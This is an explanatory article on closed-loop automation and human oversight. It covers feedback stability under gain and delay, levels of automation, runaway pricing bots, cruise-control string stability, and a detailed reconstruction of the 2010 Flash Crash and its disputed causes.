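# Closed-loop automation and the loss of human oversight in trading and industry

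## What a closed loop is and where people stand in it

Closed-loop automation is the control of a process by equipment or software that measures the results of its own actions and acts again without waiting for a person. Household thermostats work this way, as do the controllers that hold a chemical reactor at its working temperature, the relays that disconnect a faulty power line, and many of the programs that trade shares and currencies. Most of these loops run for years unnoticed. A few have failed and caused great damage, and a common explanation afterwards is that the firm had taken people out of the loop. Testing that explanation requires knowing what a loop consists of, how markets and plants join many loops together, and how much time a supervising person has.

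### Open and closed loops

A boiler on a timer is an open loop. It burns for two hours every morning whether the house is freezing or already warm, because nothing measures the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on if the room is too cold, and measures again. The boiler's heat changes the temperature, which determines what the boiler does next. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on industrial control systems, also lists a manual mode, in which people do all the controlling.

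A closed loop corrects for things nobody foresaw, such as an open window. But it depends entirely on its measurement, so a thermostat above a radiator will leave the rest of the house cold.

Every closed loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor takes a measurement. The controller compares it with a target, which engineers call the set point, and works out a response. The actuator carries out that response.

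| Part | Thermostat | Chemical reactor | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer | Temperature probe in the vessel | Feed of prices and trades from the exchange |
| Target | 20 °C | 80 °C | One tenth of all trading in a share |
| Controller | Thermostat's switching rule | Industrial computer | Rule for the size and timing of the next order |
| Actuator | Boiler | Valve on the cooling water | Connection that sends orders to the exchange |

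Many chemical reactions give off heat, and heat speeds them up, so a mixture that gets slightly too hot tends to get hotter. This is positive feedback, a response that enlarges a deviation. The reactor's controller opens the cooling valve as the temperature rises. This is negative feedback, a response that shrinks a deviation. The reactor stays under control only while the cooling outpaces the heating. Even negative feedback can go wrong, depending on its gain (how strongly the controller responds) and its delay (how long the response takes to have an effect).

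The trading column differs from the other two in that the program acts on a market made up of other traders, many of them also programs. Cooling water behaves the same way whoever opens the valve, but these traders read the same prices as the program and change their orders in response.

### How orders become prices

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to match buyers with sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book is the list of all offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order can wait in the list until someone accepts its price, while a market order matches at once with orders already waiting. According to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015), a market order is certain to trade but never gets better than the best price on display. A limit order may get a better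 price, but it may never trade.

Gould and colleagues give an example in which the highest offer to buy is $1.50 and the lowest offer to sell is $1.53, so the gap between them, called the spread, is three cents. A trader sends an order to sell four lots at any price down to $1.47. Two lots match with buyers at $1.50, one with a buyer at $1.49 and one with a buyer at $1.48. The seller gets $1.4925 on average. The best remaining offer to buy is $1.48, so the spread has widened to five cents. If the trader had asked for $1.54 instead, the order would have joined the queue and left the best buying and selling prices unchanged.

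The price can fall in this way even if nobody's view of the asset has changed. One sell order used up the highest bids, and every program that reads the price now takes in a lower number. This is coupling, a link through which one system's actions become another system's inputs. How far the price falls depends on liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

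Market makers supply a good part of that liquidity. They continually offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the spread between the two prices. They risk holding an asset that loses value, or trading with someone who knows more than they do. Their offers in an order book are ordinary limit orders, which they can cancel.

Execution algorithms have the narrower job of carrying out a large order without moving the price too much. An investor who sold a large amount all at once would push the price down, so the program splits the order and feeds it to the market in pieces. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study by central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), estimated that these programs handle 10–20% of immediate-delivery currency trading, or roughly $200–400 billion a day. The simplest kind divides the order evenly over time, so $60 million over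 an hour becomes $1 million a minute. In its plainest form, it is close to an open loop because it follows its schedule whatever the market does, but current versions vary the timing and wait for better prices within set limits. A percentage-of-volume algorithm closes the loop by estimating how much everyone is trading and adjusting its own pace to keep a fixed share. It sells faster in a busy market and slower in a quiet one, so it cannot guarantee to finish by any given time. The volume it measures includes trades that other programs made in reaction to its own. The BIS group concluded that execution algorithms help the currency market in normal conditions, but that self-reinforcing loops could still set off a sharp price move.

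The order book's rules give high-frequency traders a reason to compete on speed. The best price trades first, and among orders at the same price the earliest one does, so arriving a few millionths of a second sooner can decide who gets the trade. The glossary of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, follows European law in defining a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* by three elements: equipment that minimises delay, large numbers of messages within the day, and a system that determines orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". High-frequency firms may make markets or look for other people's outdated prices to trade against, and many do both.

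### Layers of control in a plant

A refinery or power station contains hundreds of loops, which engineers arrange in layers. The usual scheme is the Purdue model, which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) use in their joint guidance on artificial intelligence in industrial systems. The bottom layer consists of field devices, such as sensors and valves. Local controllers sit above them, each regulating one process or machine. The next layer supervises a whole production line and includes the screens that operators watch. The fourth layer contains systems for the entire site, such as production scheduling and historical records, and the top layer consists of ordinary business networks.

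The layers connect by passing targets downwards and measurements upwards. In a reactor, an upper loop might measure the temperature of the mixture and work out how much cooling water it needs. That figure becomes the target of a lower loop, which moves the valve until the flow matches it. NIST gives cycle times for such nested loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. On an ordinary shift, the control-room operator changes the top loop's target, watches trends and answers alarms, but doesn't adjust the valve or the flow directly.

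In pipelines, railways and power grids, which cover long distances, the control centre polls remote sites for data at intervals, every 5 or every 60 seconds in one of NIST's examples. Many faults need a faster response, so protective relays are programmed so they can act without instructions from the centre. A protection trip is an automatic disconnection that occurs when a measurement crosses a set limit. Chemical plants have an equivalent in the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state. Designers traditionally kept this system entirely separate from the ordinary controls so that one failure could not disable both, but some newer designs let the two communicate.

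### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* if each action waits for that person's approval, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if the person can neither approve nor stop an action in time. A person can also be the controller that closes the loop, as when a sensor reports an overheating server room and someone in the control centre switches on the spare air conditioning.

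In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that policymakers took an engineering term for someone who could halt a system and loosened it to cover people with no real chance of doing so. Their example of someone who had a real chance is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. By their account, Petrov had 30 minutes, whereas automated systems now act in milliseconds. They add that supervisors get bored and lose their skills. The argument about speed is strong for fast systems but has little bearing on slow ones, and many industrial processes give an operator more than half an hour.

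Legal definitions of algorithmic trading can cover very different levels of human involvement. The FCA's entry *algorithmic trading* requires "limited or no human intervention", and under the UK text in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a system meets that test if it makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. A trader who personally approves every sale and leaves only the choice of exchange and timing to a program can fall under the same definition as a firm whose programs run all day unattended.

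For finer distinctions, engineers still turn to a scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by setting out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
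4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. It reports only if the person asks.
9. It reports only if its own rules call for a report.
10. Its own rules also determine whether to do the job at all.

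At level 3, trading software compares several ways of selling a block of shares and recommends one, and the trader places the orders by hand. In a plant, software at this level recommends servicing a pump next week, and the engineers decide whether to schedule it. At level 5, a program prepares a batch of orders and sends them when the trader clicks, or a supervisory system proposes a new reactor temperature and applies it when the operator confirms. At level 7, a high-frequency program posts and cancels offers all day and reports each trade to the firm's screens, or a relay opens a circuit breaker and then notifies the control centre.

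Levels 1 to 5 keep the person in the loop, level 6 puts the person on the loop, and levels 7 and above take the person out of the loop for the individual action. Level 6 is hard to assign because "plenty of time" depends on the process as much as on the design. A system that finishes its work in a millisecond effectively operates at level 7, even if it has the stop button of a level 6 design. The scale also describes one decision at a time, so an investor may be at level 1 for the decision to sell and at level 7 for each of the thousand small orders that follow.

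### How much time a person has

The shortest times come from share trading. When news makes a waiting order out of date, some programs race to trade against it before its owner's program can cancel it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using exchange messages that include failed attempts, which ordinary market data leave out. They found about one race a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data were 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, so the figures are over a decade old.

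| Event | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Race between trading programs | 5–10 millionths of a second | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Price update on a large currency platform | 5 thousandths of a second | BIS |
| Relay and breaker disconnect a faulty high-voltage line | About a tenth of a second or less | Common engineering figure |
| Person presses a button at an expected signal | About a fifth of a second | Common laboratory figure |
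| Control centre polls a remote site | 5 to 60 seconds | NIST |
| Operator notices an unfamiliar alarm, finds the cause and acts | Minutes | Rough estimate |
| Large vessel heats or cools appreciably | Minutes to hours | Rough estimate |

A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button, even when they already know which one, and 20,000 to 40,000 trading races could run back to back in that time. Diagnosing a problem takes far longer. Nobody can therefore be in the loop for a relay trip or a high-frequency quote, and a person on the loop can stop only later actions, because many have already happened by the time they intervene. In a large vessel where conditions change slowly, operators have time to phone someone and debate what to do, at least until a reaction starts to run away. For artificial intelligence in industrial plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting its active control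 of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

It is hard to tell whether instability comes from removing people or from the speed and coupling of the loops, because firms do not remove people at random. NIST gives the usual reason for automatic control, which is that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably. The loops without people are therefore often the fastest ones, and a simple count of failures would wrongly attribute the effects of speed to the absence of people. The informative cases are those where only one of these factors is present. If the absence of people is the cause, slow and isolated loops should also become unstable when unattended, and a person with the authority to intervene should usually be able to prevent the failure. If speed and coupling are the cause, fast and coupled loops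 should fail even with operators present, and slowing or separating the loops should help even when nobody is watching.

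## How feedback loops become unstable

A controller can push a measurement toward its target and still make the deviation grow if it pushes too hard or acts on old readings. In a simple loop, this happens under an exact condition that a few lines of arithmetic can explain.

### Gain and delay

Suppose a chemical reactor is 10 °C too hot. Once a minute its controller reads the temperature and cools the mixture by a fraction k of the error, the distance from the target. The fraction k is the gain. If the reading is d minutes old, the rule is:

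next error = present error − k × (error d minutes ago)

With no delay, a controller that corrects by k times the error each minute multiplies the error by 1 − k. At k = 0.6, 40% of the error remains after one minute and 16% after two. At k = 1, it disappears in one minute. When k is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. When k is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the error grows without limit.

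The table uses the same gain of 0.6 with readings of different ages. The reactor was on target until minute 0, so a controller with old readings does nothing at first.

| Age of reading | Min. 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −4.4 | −3.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −10.4 | −9.2 | −4.4 |

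With a one-minute delay, the controller first overcorrects at minute 2. The reactor is only 4 degrees too hot by then, but the controller is still using the minute-old reading of 10, so it takes off another 6 degrees and leaves the mixture 2 degrees too cold. These swings die away within about 15 minutes. With a two-minute delay they barely shrink, and at minute 11 the reactor is 10 degrees too hot again.

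In general, the error dies out only if k lies between 0 and 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). Hrabalová and Tomášek credit an equivalent formula to Levin and May in *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method*. The derivation assumes that each step multiplies the error by the same number z, which may be complex to represent a swing. Substituting this into the rule gives z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0, and the error dies out if every solution has a size below 1. When k reaches 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), the largest solutions have a size of exactly 1, so the error keeps swinging at the same height forever, repeating every 4d + 2 steps.

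The limit on the gain is therefore 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with a delay of two and 0.15 with a delay of ten. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same equation to describe neural network training with delayed corrections. In its simulation, a gain of 0.2, which is safe without delay, made the error diverge at a delay of ten steps.

Hrabalová and Tomášek give a simpler condition for a controller that acts continuously: the rate of correction multiplied by the delay must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. Doubling the delay therefore halves the highest safe rate of correction. A controller that corrects at a rate of 30% a minute can tolerate a delay of just over five minutes.

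Another remedy is for the controller to wait after each action until it can see the result. The limit then goes back to 2, but the controller acts only once every d + 1 minutes. *DREAM* (Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off in optimisation, where a program looks for the lowest point of a function by following its slope. It builds on a proof by Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro that, for a broad class of methods, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the delay plus one, whether or not the program waits. The paper presents a method that acts at every step on old information and comes close to that bound. Two standard fast methods cannot come close to it, even with a delay of one step. Good design can therefore avoid the instability, but some of the lost time is unavoidable.

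### Two controllers that are stable only apart

Suppose a second team fits its own controller to the same reactor, also with a gain of 0.6 and a one-minute delay. Each controller subtracts 0.6 times the old error, so together they subtract 1.2 times it. At this delay, the error swings grow when the combined gain is above 1. Starting from 10 degrees too hot, the error runs 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1, −25.5.

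With a delay of one step, the equation for z becomes z² − z + k = 0. Its two solutions multiply to k, and when k is above a quarter they are equal in size, so each has a size of √k. With one controller, k is 0.6 and the size is √0.6, or 0.77, so the swings shrink by 23% a minute. With both, k is 1.2 and the size is √1.2, or 1.095, so the swings grow by nearly 10% a minute and double about every eight minutes. Without the delay, the error would shrink even with both controllers, going from 10 to −2 to 0.4, because 1.2 is well below the limit of 2.

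Testing each controller alone would not reveal this. Each team would switch the other controller off, disturb the reactor, watch the error fade and correctly record a gain 40% below the limit. But when both controllers run, the sum of their gains must stay below the limit. Two controllers with this delay are safe if each gain is below 0.5, and ten are safe if each is below 0.1, so a team needs to know how many other controllers are running. Teams in a plant can ask each other, but a trading firm doesn't know its competitors' gains and can't switch on their programs for a test.

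Control engineers have looked for rules that would make it safe to design control loops separately. *A Lyapunov Characterization of Robust D-Stability with Application to Decentralized Integral Control* (2026) examines when a single cap on the gain can keep a system stable whichever of its loops are closed. The analysis covers slow-acting controllers on an already stable process, and it assumes a known model of the whole process. Plant engineers may have such a model, but nobody has one for a market.

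Feedback loops can become unstable on real roads when cars use adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the one in front. In a line of these cars, each car's speed is an input to the controller of the car behind it. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews a simple model in which a single car behind a steady leader always returns to its proper distance. In this model, a long line of cars damps disturbances only if the time gap between cars is at least twice the time a car takes to adjust its speed.

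Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven car models from the 2018 model year over more than 1,200 miles in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found that all seven would amplify disturbances along a line of cars. They then checked one model on the road, with seven identical cars following a leader. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the disturbance grew to 25 mph by the end of the line, even though any one of these cars would have passed a test behind a steady leader. (Korbmacher and colleagues, citing the later journal version, give 19 mph instead of 25.)

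### Two booksellers and a runaway price

Positive feedback amplifies an error instead of pushing against it as the reactor's controllers did, so it can run away even without a delay. The biologist Michael Eisen described a clear case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A member of his laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

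The new copies came from two established sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the margin because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered it.

One full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of nearly 27%. Applying the two ratios to the first price Eisen reported gives:

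| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 10 | about $18.7 million | about $23.7 million |

Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57 on the second day, less than two dollars from the calculated figure. It peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed. The new price of $134.97 is again 1.27 times $106.23, so bordeebook's program was probably still running, and profnath's change alone was probably enough to break the loop.

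Each seller's rule sets its price at a fixed ratio to the other's. Neither rule is dangerous if the rival's price doesn't change, because it sets one price and stops. When both rules are running, the outcome depends on the product of the two ratios. If the product is above 1, the prices rise without limit, and if it is below 1, they fall towards zero. Neither seller could have calculated the product from its own program, which contained only one of the ratios.

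Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* pointed out that the programs seemed to check prices only once a day, which kept the spiral slow. A price of $135 needs about 51 rounds to reach the peak, which takes seven weeks at one round a day. Two programs that repriced every second would reach it in under a minute.

### What a person adds

Anyone who looked at the Amazon page could tell that the price was absurd. This plausibility check relied on information that neither pricing rule used, such as what a textbook is worth and the used copies at $35.54. People can also set limits that work without anyone watching. Eisen noted that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. A ceiling of $1,000 would have stopped a climb from $135 after about nine rounds.

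A program can therefore do part of the person's job if somebody thought of the limit beforehand. It is harder to write down everything an experienced operator might know, such as that a fitter replaced a sensor this morning and its readings look odd. But this knowledge helps only if the operator is watching. The booksellers could have changed their prices at any time, but they let them rise into the millions.

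People also add delay. A reactor controller with a gain of 0.8 and no delay is stable, because its gain is well below the stability limit of 2. If an operator must approve each correction and approval takes two minutes, the limit falls to 0.62. The swings grow by about 8% a minute, even if the operator approves every correction promptly and makes no mistakes. A person on the loop does not delay ordinary corrections, so in a fast loop this arrangement can be safer than having a person in the loop.

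Driving experiments show that loops made of people can become unstable too. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and others in which 22 people drove around a circular track. Small variations in their driving grew into a traffic jam, even though there was no bottleneck. In later trials on a similar track, one automated car among about twenty others removed the stop-and-go wave. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave came back when a person took control of that car's speed again. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) that a single automated car also smoothed the traffic around it on a four-lane stretch of motorway near Nashville.

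Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, found nearly the opposite. In their experiment, a line of 25 human drivers damped small disturbances, while a simulated line of cars on cruise control turned them into stop-and-go waves. They attribute the difference to how people vary their following distance: above a certain speed, drivers often leave much more room than a fixed time gap would require, and the extra room absorbs the braking of the car in front. The comparison is uneven because the experiment used real drivers but only a model of cruise control. Traffic also stays stable more easily in a straight line than on a circular track, where a disturbance comes back around.

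Together, the traffic studies suggest that a loop's stability depends more on the details of the control rule, above all its delay, than on whether a person or a program applies it. Drivers produced jams with no automation present, and one well-designed automated car removed them. But Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial cruise control often does worse than human drivers because manufacturers tune it for comfort, which makes it slow to respond. One set of tests measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds.

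### Where the linear model stops

The stability condition assumes a linear model, in which gain and delay are constant and the response is proportional to the error, however large the error. This model works well for small deviations from a steady state, but real systems depart from it in several ways when deviations are large.

The growing swings in the reactor example would eventually level off at a fixed size, because a cooling valve can only open so far. But if even a fully open valve can't keep up with the reaction's heat, the temperature rises out of control. In the cruise-control test, the system did not work below 25 mph, so it switched off when the last car slowed too much, leaving the driver to deal with the disturbance at its largest.

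In a market, the gain can change because it depends partly on liquidity. Bajpai argues in a theoretical paper, *Markets as Adversarial Control Systems*, that when prices suddenly jump, each market maker's best move is to widen its spread or withdraw, even though this destabilises the market as a whole. Suppose a selling program runs at k = 0.6 with a delay of one step, and enough market makers leave that each order moves the price twice as far. The loop now runs at k = 1.2 and is unstable, even though the program hasn't changed. Many traders did withdraw during the US stock market crash of May 2010.

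A generator just inside its voltage limit keeps running and helps steady the grid, but a slightly larger deviation triggers a protection trip, which abruptly disconnects it. The remaining generators then face a bigger disturbance with less equipment to correct it, and some of them may trip too, as happened in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. A grid can therefore recover from every small disturbance its engineers test and still collapse after a slightly larger one.

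## Trading algorithms that react to one another

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points, and by CNNMoney's count about $1 trillion of market value had briefly vanished. Worry about European government debt had pushed prices down all day, but no news explains why they fell so far at 2:45 p.m. and then recovered. The Flash Crash, as traders came to call it, is unusually well documented because regulators can see which account made each trade in the futures market where it began.

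### The selling rule

The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The buyer of one E-mini gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves, so a contract was worth about $55,000 that day. All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic exchange in Chicago, and share prices tend to follow the E-mini's price.

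At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when buyers were already scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but according to CNNMoney, press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. Waddell & Reed said that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

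People at the company decided to sell and chose the program. It was a percentage-of-volume algorithm, set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order. The order took about 20 minutes, whereas one of this size would typically take several hours, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010).

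The rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. On most days that is reasonable. But the program's own sales add to the volume, and so does every resale by the traders who buy from it. If each contract it sells leads others to trade m extra contracts among themselves, then:

volume this minute = ordinary trading + (1 + m) × 9% of last minute's volume

With m at zero, volume settles about 10% above its ordinary level. With m at 5, it settles at a little over twice the ordinary level, and the program sells twice as fast as its owner would expect from a normal day. Volume grows without limit only if m is above about 10. Nobody can read m directly from the records, since much of the trading would have happened anyway, but a 9% rule amplifies heavy reselling well before volume grows without limit. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) uses the engineering term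 for this loop, positive feedback. The Economist called it a "negative feedback loop", presumably meaning a harmful one.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

| Eastern time | Event | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company starts its order | People chose the sale and the rule; a program sends the orders |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and long-term investors buy | Mixed |
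| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought; the E-mini falls about 3% | Mostly automatic |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings | Automatic |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain; the exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds | Automatic |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover | Probably mostly automatic |
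| 2:45–3:00 | Many share-trading programs pause, and staff decide whether to restart them | Automatic pauses, then human decisions |
| About 2:51 | The sell order finishes | Automatic; nobody stopped it |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its price before the fall | Mixed |

Programs reacted to one another most clearly in the 14 seconds before the pause. High-frequency traders hold small positions for short periods, so a firm that had just bought soon wanted to sell, and the most likely buyer was another high-frequency trader. The staff called this "hot-potato" trading. It produced high volume but almost no lasting demand, yet the selling rule counted all of those trades as volume.

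No person could have intervened between two of these resales, but the sell order ran for 13 minutes before the price reached its lowest point, and the price was dropping fast for over four of those minutes. Someone watching the order with the authority to stop it would have had a fair chance to do so, and a price limit in the program would not have required anyone to intervene.

A safeguard called stop logic triggered the five-second pause. The exchange's computers halt trading when a chain of automatic orders would push the E-mini more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, and an auction sets the first price afterwards. According to a speech by CME Group, the exchange's owner, the market reopened three ticks (0.75 points) higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. Five seconds is long enough for a person to notice a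 halt but hardly long enough to decide to buy, so programs probably placed most of the early orders that turned the price around. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, though one episode can't rule out that the price was about to turn anyway.

### How the fall reached shares

Arbitrage traders link futures to shares. When the E-mini was cheap compared with the shares in the index, they bought E-minis and at the same time sold either those shares or SPY, a fund that holds all of them. This brought new buyers to the futures market and carried the selling into the share market. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, considered this connection a major lesson of the day. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit" and that the links between markets made the disruption worse.

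People played a larger part in the stock market. Many market makers' programs were designed to pause when prices moved past a set threshold, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. Some firms told regulators they had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Market makers widened their spreads or withdrew altogether, and a few tried to trade by hand but couldn't keep up. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but together the withdrawals removed most of the remaining buyers.

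Meanwhile, the fall triggered stop-loss orders, which many private investors had placed to sell a share once it fell to a given price. Some of these orders could be filled only at stub quotes, prices as low as a penny that market makers posted only because they had to display some price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. According to The Economist, the New York Stock Exchange also paused trading in some shares while rival exchanges carried on, which diverted orders to venues with even fewer buyers.

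The worst prices came partly from automatic orders that nobody was checking and partly from supervisors who judged it best to stay out of the market. These supervisors were already at their desks, so a rule requiring them to be there would not have helped. They had no quick way to find out whether the fall had a real cause.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, objected to the staff report's emphasis on a single seller. It noted that the seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It also said the seller made more than half of its sales while the price was rising. The regulators' figures support this last point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The low share during the steepest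 fall also fits the program's rule, because selling 9% of the previous minute's volume amounts to a 5% share if volume jumps by 80% in a minute.

CME Group had an interest in defending both its market and its customer, but its numbers are useful. Whether they show that the seller was not to blame depends on what the order is compared with. Total volume is a poor comparison because so much of it consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts, and sorted the accounts by how much each traded and what it held at the end of each minute and day. Between 2:32 and the pause, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fund company sold about 35,000 in the same period, which is roughly the whole difference.

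That shortfall was also far more than the usual intermediaries would hold. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and about 190 less active accounts as market makers. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, even at the height of the crash. Traders they call "opportunistic" took most of the excess, and many of these were probably buying futures and selling shares.

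For each second, the study compared the change in the holdings of the 16 high-frequency trading accounts with the change in price during that second and the 20 before it. On the three ordinary days, these traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, then to reverse within about ten seconds. While the price was collapsing, this relationship did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders, but the corresponding relationship for market makers did. The high-frequency traders' share of trading fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual.

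An unchanged rule can do more damage in a thinner market, because each sale moves the price further, so this finding doesn't fully clear high-frequency trading of blame. The traders' ordinary behaviour also differed from what one expects of a market maker. In the last 100 contracts before the lowest selling price rose, they did 58% of the buying that used up waiting offers, compared with 34% at other times. They were taking the last offers at the old price just before it rose. The study covers only completed trades, so it can't show which firms cancelled their orders to buy.

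#### The spoofing case

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home near Heathrow Airport, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge how many people want to buy or sell. According to the CFTC's complaint (2015), Sarao's program kept four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the order book at consecutive price levels. Any program that read the book would have counted these orders as real supply. In *Release Number 7156-15* (2015), the CFTC said that his conduct had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, which is a weaker claim than that he caused it.

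Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and admitted the CFTC's allegations in the settlement described in its *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). A court banned him from trading and ordered him to pay about $38.6 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016). The plea establishes what he did, but it is weak evidence of how much his conduct moved the market, which no trial examined.

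The effect was probably limited. The complaint lists 12 example days, and there was no comparable crash on the other 11. According to the prosecutors' chronology, he switched the program off at about 2:40, some five minutes before the lowest price. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the day's trading to the thousandth of a second and concluded that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused it. They agreed with the regulators' first account that the causes were the state of the market and a large order carried out in "a particularly dislocating manner" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*). Grundfest was himself a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016).

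#### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, emphasize the link between the E-mini and SPY. Both follow the same index, so their prices should match almost exactly, and arbitrage traders profit from closing any gap. Using the detailed price record and the large seller's own trades, they found that this arbitrage had broken down before the crash. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that at the gap's widest, anyone could have bought an E-mini for over 1% less than SPY buyers were bidding, but nobody bought enough to close the gap. The shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were also the first to crash.

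A seller cut off from other markets can sell only to local buyers. Most of the order went through after the link had failed, and Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the order. They call their evidence suggestive and do not know why the arbitrage stopped. The cause may have been a technical fault or fear, since a trader who sees two prices for the same thing may suspect that one is wrong or that exchanges will later cancel the trade.

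Chilton blamed the links between markets for spreading the fall, while Menkveld and Yueshen blame the breakdown of those links. Each explanation can be right for different minutes of the fall. Arbitrage first carried selling from futures to shares, which eased the pressure on the E-mini. When arbitrage stopped, the E-mini had to absorb the remaining selling alone. Links between markets spread a disturbance, but they also divide it among more markets, so separating markets is not a sure way to make them safer.

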